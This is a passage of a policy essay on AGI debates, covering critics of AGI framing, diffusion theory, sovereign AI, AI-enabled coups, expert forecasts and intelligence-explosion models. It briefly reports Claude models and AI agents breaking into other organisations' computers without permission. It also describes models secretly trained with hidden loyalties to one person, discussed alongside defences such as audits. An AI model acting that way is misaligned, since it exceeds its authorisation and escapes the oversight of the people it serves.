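Abiri wants governments to regulate AI because of its security dangers. Other critics think security and AGI already take up too much of the debate. Salvaggio uses the term "generality debt" for decisions people put off because they expect a future general system to solve the problem. A city that waits for AI to fix its traffic may neglect its buses, and will be worse off if the system never comes. Even if it does come, someone will still have to decide whose journeys matter most.

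AI Now's researchers object that talk of AGI also gives people who build or use AI authority over fields they do not know. Nurses have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have campaigned against facial recognition in classrooms. Salvaggio similarly points out that trade unions have had little part in discussions of AGI, although its developers expect it to transform work.

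Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, describes people who worry about AGI as well-meaning but thinks their vocabulary hides the power of companies. He complains that they discuss laws to stop AGI from controlling society but avoid asking how AI companies might do so. He also fears that describing current AI as nearly superhuman encourages people to trust it with work it cannot do reliably.

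Lindsay sees the same problem in the armed forces. He compares AGI with cyberwar, where predictions of catastrophe drew attention away from everyday espionage. He thinks governments neglect dangers such as commanders expecting too much of AI, AI failing to shorten wars, and officers losing the ability to think without it. He also worries more about a financial crisis after a collapse in AI investment than about an intelligence explosion.

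Khlaaf and Myers West argue that ordinary safeguards can be lost when AI companies borrow the term "safety case" from engineering. In engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers check it against a numerical limit. At the strictest of four standard levels, for example, a protective system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. They object that AI companies use the term for broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a limit or specifying the use. A military buyer might wrongly assume that such a model had met the usual engineering standard. Khlaaf and Myers West compare general tests of AI to certifying every kind of aircraft with one examination.

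### Interested speakers and requests for rules

A claim can be true even if AI companies profit from it. Drug companies profit when people believe their medicines work, and some do work. Regulators deal with this conflict of interest by requiring trials rather than rejecting whatever the companies say. Under the same approach, governments would test AI models themselves and hear from people who do not stand to gain.

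The events of 2026 also complicate the claim that companies use AGI to escape regulation. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the employees who asked for tools to pace AI. Many of these employees probably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Musk supported Amodei's September call for slower progress. In November, Amodei proposed binding rules.

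Lindsay argued in 2025 that large AI companies favour safety rules because the rules make it harder for new competitors to enter the market, and Sacks voiced the same suspicion the following September. Companies also risk little by asking for rules if nobody expects the government to impose them. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes political inaction in Washington as an obstacle to the executives' demands, and Garekar thought major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident.

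If resisting rules and requesting them both count as proof of self-interest, nothing a company does could count against the charge. A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its statements. Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks and lost business because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Marketing is a poor explanation for either, though neither proves that the company's leaders are right about AGI.

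### Which charges survive the progress of 2026

Several of these critics' arguments relied on AI being weak. In 2025 Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero", partly because he thought computers cannot care about anything or exercise human judgement. Salvaggio called the technology "hopelessly stupid", and Belsunces Gonçalves treated AGI as technically infeasible. AI Now dismissed FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, as measuring only a narrow ability to answer questions with clear answers.

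By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, where the best score in July 2025 had been about 5%. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics, which had no known answer to reproduce. These results make a near-zero estimate a poor basis for policy, and they refute the claim that progress towards AGI is only a story told to investors. They do not prove that AI can do everything people can, which is what Lindsay meant by AGI.

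The complaint that AGI is a vague term still holds, because AI has improved without people agreeing on a definition. As models improve, they meet more of the looser definitions, which gives people more to disagree about. Trump's decision to call all AI "Super Intelligence" has made the problem worse. Governments can avoid much of this problem by writing rules about specific abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, instead of about AGI.

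The evidence about profit also holds as AI improves, since companies can benefit from a claim whether AI is weak or strong. Abiri's argument about security becomes stronger as AI improves, because a more capable model does more damage if it spreads without safeguards. Progress in AI doesn't strengthen his weaker claim that regulation causes little delay.

Critics are only partly right that AGI claims distract from present harms. Workers and patients have more reason to demand a say now that AI can do more of the work that affects them, and people may check a system less carefully when it is usually right. But critics can no longer dismiss loss of control as an imaginary problem that distracts from real ones, because Claude models have already entered other organisations' computers without permission. A law requiring companies to report such incidents and pay for the damage would address a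 present harm and provide evidence about the larger danger.

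## Other accounts of what is strategically at stake in AI

A government can reject AGI as a policy goal and still expect AI to change its power and security. Some scholars think the advantage will go to the country that uses AI most widely, regardless of who builds the best system first. Governments without leading laboratories worry about relying on foreign companies. Other writers worry most about what their own leaders, or the AI companies, could do with advanced AI at home.

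### Ding's theory of diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied how earlier technologies changed the ranking of the great powers. He argues that the leaders of past industrial revolutions were the countries that spread general-purpose technologies through their whole economies. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, is useful in many industries and makes other inventions more valuable. The leading countries "were not necessarily the ones that monopolized cutting edge innovations", Ding told Wang (2025) in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*.

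Many scholars had expected the strongest country to be the one that dominated "leading sectors", meaning new and fast-growing industries such as cotton textiles or chemicals. Ding thinks what happens in the rest of the economy matters more. If one country raises productivity by 50% in an industry that makes up 3% of its economy, its output rises by 1.5%. A rival that raises productivity by only 10%, but in industries that make up 60% of its economy, gains 6%.

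Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, covers three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because machines spread through many trades. Its mechanics' institutes taught engineering in the evenings, and associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the most celebrated chemists, but the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, when many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. Ding argues that Japan never did because computers spread faster through American businesses. He attributes such differences mainly to training. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can apply a technology more than it needs a few brilliant inventors.

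Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China in AI. China looks strong on research spending, scientific papers and patents, but he finds it well behind in training software engineers and in getting businesses to adopt information technology. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* describes a 2023 paper in which he found China much weaker at diffusion than people usually assume. An article in *China Leadership Monitor* argues that this weakness matters more for AI than for most new technologies, because AI could transform so many industries. Ding thinks American officials worry too much about inventions leaking to China. He would rather they trained more AI engineers and kept admitting Chinese students, many of whom add to the American supply of engineers.

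*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a set of reviews with a reply by Ding. The reviewers find his history persuasive but question how much it can predict. David Kang thinks Japan failed to catch up partly because it had far fewer people, and even more because it grew complacent and put off economic reforms. China has four times as many people as the United States, so its economy would be as large with only a quarter of the income per person. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since its economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now at about 65%. But those figures use market exchange rates, and after adjustment for local prices China's economy is already larger than America's, so Kang's point about population is hard to dismiss.

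Daniel Drezner objects that historians can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. This objection matters less for AI, because people already use it for work as different as programming, legal drafting and mathematics. He also points out that if a shift in power takes decades, few politicians will prepare for it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding judges a country's training system by whether the technology spread. They argue that he should say beforehand which systems will work, and Ding concedes that he does not. The successful systems ranged from evening lectures to computer science degrees.

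Wei and Solingen also raise the possibility that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can replace the workers who would otherwise have to learn to use it. Electricity spread slowly partly because factories needed electricians and new layouts. If a company could run a thousand copies of an AI engineer, it would not have to wait for universities to train people. Computing power would then be the main limit, and the country with the best models and the most chips might also adopt AI fastest. The three revolutions Ding studied provide no evidence about such a technology.

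### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, drew on Ding's book in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but remained tools that people controlled. They expected AI's economic effects to take decades.

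The delay comes from the steps between a capable model and a changed economy. Narayanan illustrates these steps with programming in a slide presentation that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers invented large language models, companies turned them into products such as AI code editors, and individuals then began to make simple apps with them. A world in which everyone has software made to fit their own needs is further off. At each step people have to test products, reorganise work or change rules, and they move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The essay cited a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

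In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so societies have many chances to shape the result. Many limits on AI also lie outside the AI itself, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A drug that a model designed in an afternoon would still need years of clinical trials to show that it was safe.

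The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) took a similar view of policy that July. Its *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) praises the White House for leaving the term out of its AI Action Plan, calls AGI arbitrary, and argues that the United States lacks evidence-based plans for deploying and adopting AI. CNAS still studies AGI, however, and its *Superpowers and AGI* examines how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power because of it.

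#### Resilience or prevention

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should deal with dangerous AI capabilities mainly through resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that the alternative, nonproliferation, which means keeping capable models away from people who might misuse them, is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Governments have been able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The methods for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A ban on releasing dangerous models might therefore delay their spread by a few months. For a longer delay, governments would have to license models and control what researchers share,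 and a single discovery that made training much cheaper could still make those controls ineffective.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders have used the same tools, often with better access to the systems they were testing, and this has improved security. Against biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also hinder attackers who don't use AI.

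They acknowledge that this approach depends on governments doing ordinary work well, such as passing laws, coordinating agencies and paying to defend schools, hospitals and power grids. They call the American record so far underwhelming. If officials allow dangerous models to spread because resilience is the better policy, but then neglect resilience because it is difficult, the public gets neither kind of protection.

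Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. An intelligence agency doesn't have to wait either, since a few hundred government hackers could put a new model to use within weeks, long before it affected the wider economy. Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that one country will suddenly dominate the world economy, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could gain a sudden advantage in cyberwar.

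#### Their answer to the advances of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor kept their theory as AI advanced in 2026 but qualified it. Narayanan (2026) said in a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the theory holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but did not expect any laboratory achievement to suddenly put everyone out of work.

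In September, Narayanan responded to Anthropic's chart of how far it had automated its own work. "Level 4" automation was rising, while "Level 5", the most complete kind, was still at zero. He argued that handing tasks to AI is a long way from AI improving itself. AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need programmers, and it is unclear whether users are getting better software. He expects people to keep doing the parts of a job that nobody can define clearly enough to hand over. This keeps people in control, so he wants regulators to focus on fully autonomous self-improvement rather than on how much computing power a company uses. Amodei's proposed speed limit has a similar target, although the two men disagree about how fast AI will change the world.

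In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation to study what delays AI's effects. Kapoor et al. expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Three days later, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) drew the opposite conclusion from AI's success at tasks with checkable answers. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and superintelligence to follow by 2030.

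AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the rival view that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived, even though electricity and the internet took decades to do so. Narayanan's "unless and until" qualification makes his theory easier to defend against such critics but less useful as a forecast. A government that thinks recursive self-improvement could happen within a few years cannot count on having decades to adapt.

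### Dependence on foreign AI

Most countries have no laboratory that can match the leading American and Chinese ones, so their governments have little prospect of reaching AGI first. Many worry more about relying on foreign models, chips and cloud services. A foreign supplier could raise its prices, read sensitive data or build its own country's political limits into a model. Its government could also order it to cut off foreign customers.

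This danger already has precedents. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries, including NATO allies such as Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. When the US government temporarily banned two Anthropic models in June 2026, any foreign hospital or ministry that relied on one of them could only wait or switch to another model.

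Governments call their response "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run and control itself. The cheapest approach is to run a downloadable foreign model on domestic computers. The foreign developer then cannot withdraw the model or see the data, but the country still depends on others for the next version and may not know about hidden flaws. Training a domestic model gives a government more control but costs much more. CNAS keeps an index of government-backed sovereign AI projects since 2023.

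In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to compete to build a national AI model. The state would provide computing power and data, and eliminate teams in stages. In January 2026 officials dropped the team led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because its model used a trained component from the Chinese model Qwen. They wanted a model that Koreans had built themselves, not just a good Korean-language model.

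India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The mission rents chips to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. In April 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a large model that would work well in Indian languages.

Both programmes rely on chips from Nvidia, so they reduce dependence on foreign models but not on American hardware. The programmes are also small. India's five-year budget is about 3% of the $40 billion that OpenAI set out to raise in a single funding round. If Ding is right, a country might gain more by widely using cheap foreign models than by spending years building a weaker one of its own. Wei and Solingen, however, ask whether relying on foreign platforms could hinder diffusion. A government can reduce that risk without full self-sufficiency by buying from several suppliers and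 keeping a domestic model good enough for essential services.

The United States benefits from the same dependence, which Trump's export programme is meant to increase. But as the programme succeeds, its customers have more reason to want an alternative.

### Concentration of power at home

Aschenbrenner and Bengio both recognised that AI could weaken the checks on a country's own leaders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the danger in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. One such check is that soldiers might refuse orders, and replacing them with obedient machines would remove it. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, some soldiers and commanders were slow to carry out their orders or refused to, and lawmakers met and voted it down within hours.

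AI would also make plots easier to hide. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI did the work of all but ten of them, that chance would be about 90%.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could help a small group take over. A president or chief executive could replace staff with AI that obeys only that leader. Someone inside a company could secretly train models to be loyal to one person, and armed forces and government offices might then adopt those models without knowing about the loyalty. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it for planning, hacking and persuasion that nobody else could match. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and outside auditors to look for hidden loyalties.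 They also want several institutions to have access to the most capable systems, so that each can keep watch on the others.

Power could also shift without a coup. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) summarises Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's argument about an "intelligence curse". It resembles the "resource curse", the theory that governments with large incomes from oil or minerals have less need of an educated, productive population and so less reason to provide schools or freedoms. If companies could produce nearly everything by renting AI workers, the governments of rich countries might also have less reason to provide them. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, which suggests that strong institutions can prevent this if they are in place first.

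This account's weakest point is that it concerns AI that does not yet exist. Nobody has used AI to take over a government, and soldiers and police officers are still human. The account also gives little help in deciding who should have the last word. Someone who fears concentrated power has reason to take seriously both Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, which checked the government, and the Pentagon's objection to a supplier that could change its model at will, which guarded against the power of a private company.

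### Three doctrines about the future of AI

Amadori and colleagues tried to map the wider disagreement by sorting public statements by AI researchers, executives and other commentators into three doctrines:

- *Dominance:* The first state or company to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others.
- *Extinction:* People will lose control of superintelligence, which will probably lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of power.
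- *Replacement:* AI will take over much of the work that people do, but separate countries and a recognisable economy will survive.

Believers in the dominance and extinction doctrines agree that AI will soon become enormously powerful but disagree about whether its makers can control it. Believers in the replacement doctrine usually expect slower progress, and all of them deny that AI will let one country rule the rest. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the paper, runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence, but the paper presents each doctrine largely through its supporters' words.

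The paper acknowledges that many people do not fit neatly into one doctrine. Amodei appears under all three. He has written that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a "durable advantage", put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and described a future in which AI does most jobs while democracies remain in place. The replacement doctrine is especially broad, and includes both Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who expected AI to change jobs and create new ones, and Altman, who expected the price of labour to fall towards zero.

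Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor would also belong under replacement, but that label hides Ding's main point, that a technology can change which country is strongest without ending the system of states. Amadori and colleagues also describe replacement as a future in which AI does not make scientific breakthroughs by itself. AI solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so that part of the description no longer fits. Kapoor and colleagues now combine rapid progress in AI with slow change in society, a position that does not fit easily into the three doctrines. Amadori and colleagues' paper hardly mentions dependence on foreign suppliers, perhaps because it is about what AI will become rather than who will own it.

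### How the accounts compare

| Account | Prize | Time scale | What counts as winning | Main danger | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-centred | AGI, then superintelligence | Years, or months once AI automates research | Getting there first with a lead that rivals cannot close | A hostile state gets there first | Move fast, guard secrets, deny rivals chips |
| Diffusion | Higher productivity across the economy | Decades | Adopting AI in more industries, and sooner, than rivals | Protecting inventions but neglecting skills | Train many engineers and welcome foreign talent |
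| AI as normal technology | Wide benefits from AI under human control | Decades, unless AI begins to improve itself | Institutions that adapt well; no race to win | Misuse, and drastic controls that do more harm than good | Build resilience and help people adopt AI |
| Dependence | AI that a country can rely on | Already under way | No foreign government can cut off essential services | Loss of access, spying or foreign influence | Build some domestic capacity and use several suppliers |
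| Power at home | Control of the state | Once AI can replace soldiers and officials | Nobody escapes legal and political checks | A coup, or rulers who no longer need their citizens | Audit models, make AI obey the law, share access |

Several of these accounts can be true at once. RAND researchers describe competition over AI as a pentathlon, with separate races to develop AGI, strengthen the armed forces, adopt AI across the economy, dominate the global market and manage large-scale risks. A country could have the best models and still trail in adoption. People who believe the AGI-centred account would reply that the winner of the race to AGI would soon win most of the other races. Even so, Ding could be right about the next ten years and Aschenbrenner about what happens after AI can do its own research.

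Some measures make sense on nearly every account. Hospitals and power grids need better defences whether the attacker uses a stolen superintelligence or an ordinary downloaded model. Auditing models for hidden loyalties could protect a country from its own leaders, from a foreign supplier and from an AI with its own aims.

Other measures help on one account and do harm on another. Keeping Chinese researchers out of American laboratories would make spying harder but reduce the supply of engineers that diffusion depends on. Releasing models for anyone to download would help countries that fear dependence but give away part of the lead that supporters of a race want to protect. The accounts conflict most sharply over Aschenbrenner's proposed government project, which would merge the leading laboratories at a secure site. The merger might improve the country's chance of being first, but it would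 also give very few people control of the most powerful AI, out of sight of most of those who are supposed to check their power.

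## How near AGI is and whether a lead in it would be decisive

Whether Aschenbrenner's government project would be worth its dangers depends partly on how soon AGI is likely to arrive and how much power its first owner would gain. Forecasts for AGI's arrival range from the next few years to the next century, partly because forecasters answered different questions.

### What forecasters predicted

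In a 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave even odds that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar survey a year earlier had produced a date of 2060. But the 2023 survey's date for when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation was 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year difference suggests that many researchers had no settled view. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the survey's participants thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

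The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence later surveyed 475 researchers, and 76% of them thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, as Salvaggio reported in March 2025. Someone could believe this and still expect a new method to produce AGI soon. Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest because they predate most of the progress described below.

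A more recent forecast comes from a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", who are people with unusually good records of prediction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers that they submitted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

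- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

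People who quote the 2050 date often leave out the assumption behind it. A forecaster who held all of the median expert's views would see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 20% chance by 2039. The chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. The experts also rated how much AI would matter by 2040, giving a 35% chance that it would rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture, and 11% with the rise of human beings.

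AI could transform the balance of power before meeting this demanding definition, for example by doing all the work of an AI laboratory. The AI Futures Project therefore also forecasts an earlier milestone, an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

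Anthropic polled its staff and the American public in August 2026. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and notes that the two groups held similar views of what AI could already do. Anthropic's staff see more of the newest AI than most people do, but they also chose to work for a company that expects AI to become very powerful, so their optimism is not independent evidence.

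### How the forecasts compare with progress so far

The panel's record suggests that experts have been too cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a prize of $1 million. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved one of them in 88 hours, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Another, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved in November, also with the help of AI. In December, GeekRadar reported that an OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. A 60% chance by 2040 does not rule out success in 2026, but few of the experts probably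 expected two of the seven problems to be solved within about a year.

The experts also underestimated AI's progress in programming. METR measures how long a software task, in hours of a human expert's time, a model can complete with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the institute sent out its questions in April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

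The most relevant evidence about an intelligence explosion is how well AI does AI research. In *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. AI is doing a growing share of AI research, but nobody has shown that it can do all of it. People chose the eight problems in *TasteVal*, and reviewers rejected the papers from Kapoor and colleagues' test of open-ended research.

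### The obstacles of 2024

In *AI Timelines and National Security* (August 2024), Kannegieter listed obstacles that made Aschenbrenner's 2027 date for AGI look too early. He argued that language models could not reason, that developers might run out of good training data, and that models made up facts too often to be reliable.

The claim about reasoning is out of date. Kannegieter pointed to a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84% and the best model scored 43%. Less than five months later, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on puzzles of this kind, although it needed an enormous amount of computing power. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are even stronger evidence against the claim.

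The shortage of data has mattered less than Kannegieter feared in subjects where a computer can check the answers. A model can practise on mathematical problems and programs, and learn from its successes without new human writing. He foresaw the limits of this method, noting that most tasks, unlike the board game Go, have no clear win or loss, and that experts such as master chefs have never written down much of what they know. AGI in the strict sense would have to master these tasks too.

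Reliability is still a problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google tested models on questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to answer every repeat and slight variation of a question correctly. Small error rates add up in long projects. An AI researcher that got each step right 99% of the time, and never noticed its mistakes, would complete a 100-step project without error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 90% of the time. AI can catch some mistakes by running a program or checking a proof, which is another reason it has advanced fastest in programming and mathematics.

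Aschenbrenner's forecast could still fail, but a date of 2027 is much less far-fetched than it seemed in 2024.

### Which policies depend on the date

Kannegieter's argument about policy has held up better than his technical objections. He warned that leaders who thought AGI was three years away could justify nearly anything to get there first, including nationalising laboratories, restricting foreign researchers or banning some large models. If AGI were a decade further off, these measures could do more harm than good by stifling the research and international cooperation that might make AI safe.

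The value of measures that only buy time also depends heavily on when AGI arrives. Export controls that could hold China back for three years would matter most if AGI arrived during those years. If it arrives in 2050, China will have had decades to build its own chip industry. A country that expects a long contest gains more from training engineers, who would graduate too late to affect a short one.

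Other measures are worthwhile whatever the forecast. Laboratories already have models worth stealing, and AI agents have already broken into computer systems, so better security and a duty to report incidents would be useful even if AGI never arrived. Governments should also start preparations that take a long time, such as training inspectors, before they know when AGI will arrive.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recommends that governments plan for eight possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. A government that planned only for a forecast's median date would have about an even chance of being caught unprepared, even if the forecast were right. The essay adds that governments partly determine which future occurs, since tighter or looser export controls change how easily China can catch up.

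### What "never catch up" requires

Brose's claim that the United States could never recover a lost lead depends on how AI progress builds on itself. Suppose that *A* measures the capability of a country's AI, and two countries follow the same path six months apart.

In ordinary exponential growth, AI improves at a rate proportional to its current capability:

dA/dt = kA, so A(t) = A₀e^(kt).

If capability grows exponentially at a rate of k per year and the follower is six months behind, the leader is always e^(k/2) times as capable. For example, if capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. A follower that matches the leader's pace stays six months behind. It could close the gap in two years by advancing 25% faster, because it would then make two and a half years of progress at the leader's pace.

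The result changes if better AI speeds up research by more than this:

dA/dt = kA^(1+b), with b greater than 0.

The solution is A(t) = [bk(T − t)]^(−1/b), where *T* is the time at which capability would become infinite. If b = 1, this simplifies to A(t) = 1/[k(T − t)]. Suppose the leader's curve becomes infinite after three years and the follower's after three and a half. The leader's capability divided by the follower's is then

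(3.5 − t)/(3 − t).

The table compares three kinds of growth, all with the same lead at the start. In the slowest kind, AI improves by the same amount every year.

| Years from now | Fixed yearly improvement | Exponential growth | Growth that feeds on itself (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 2 |
| 2.9 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 6 |

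Even in the last column, the follower reaches every level exactly six months after the leader. If progress hits a ceiling, the follower will reach it six months later and the two will be equal again. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use those six months to defeat the follower or stop its research.

### Why real growth may not follow the curve

The curve cannot be right all the way up, since nothing real becomes infinite, but it could still describe a long stretch of progress. Whether it does depends first on whether *b* is greater than zero. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains an economic model in which AI does all the research, the supply of computing power is fixed, and *A* measures how efficiently AI uses it. In that model, b = λ − β. λ measures how much faster research goes with more researchers. It would be 1 if doubling the number of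 researchers doubled the speed of research, and is lower if they duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then *b* is 0.2 and growth is faster than exponential. If β is 0.8, *b* is −0.2, growth is slower than exponential, and the leader's relative advantage shrinks. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times as much computing power makes research only 1.9 times as fast would put λ at about 0.5. Nobody has a reliable figure for β in a future laboratory staffed by AI.

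Ord's own objection is that the equation treats every improvement as instant. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a model before that model can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a fixed period, but if they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. If no generation can take less than a month, a laboratory can complete at most 36 in three years.

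This objection makes an infinite rise much less likely, but a lead could still widen very fast. If the time between generations stayed the same and each generation's capability were the square of the previous one's, capability could go from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256. The leader would be twice as capable as a follower one generation behind, then 4 times, then 16 times.

Diminishing returns would help the follower more. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, lists them as a possible limit on growth, along with shortages of computing power and the rising cost of checking that each new system works. It adds that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one faster.

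Hardware takes much longer to improve than software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback through better software, better chip designs and greater chip production. Software has the shortest delay because a laboratory only has to train a new model, while producing more chips requires new factories. Sytsma (2026) estimates in *Decisive Economic Advantage* that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. A sudden intelligence explosion would therefore have to come mostly from using existing chips better.

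### From a technical lead to a richer economy

Sytsma, of RAND, simulated two economies, one of which starts with an AGI lead of 3 to 24 months. He varied how fast knowledge spreads, how much AI learns from use, and how quickly countries invest. The follower caught up in about 20% of the runs. The leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 39% to 62% of the runs, depending on the length of the initial lead and the speed of investment. If two economies started out equal, one would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to get that far ahead in 20 years.

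An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the model runs that reached a 100-fold gap, and these took about ten years on average to get there. In nearly all of the rest, the leading country pulled ahead by reinvesting its extra income in computing hardware, which let it use more AI and earn still more.

These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma drew each assumption at random from a wide range. For the technology gap, about five-eighths of that range was values at which the gap widens by itself, so most runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that its owners can control it.

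Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap by restricting the leader's access to chips and infrastructure once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest restrictions prevented it in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion but only 12% of cases with one. He stresses that economic dominance would not by itself allow a country to coerce others.

### How large the lead is and how easily it could vanish

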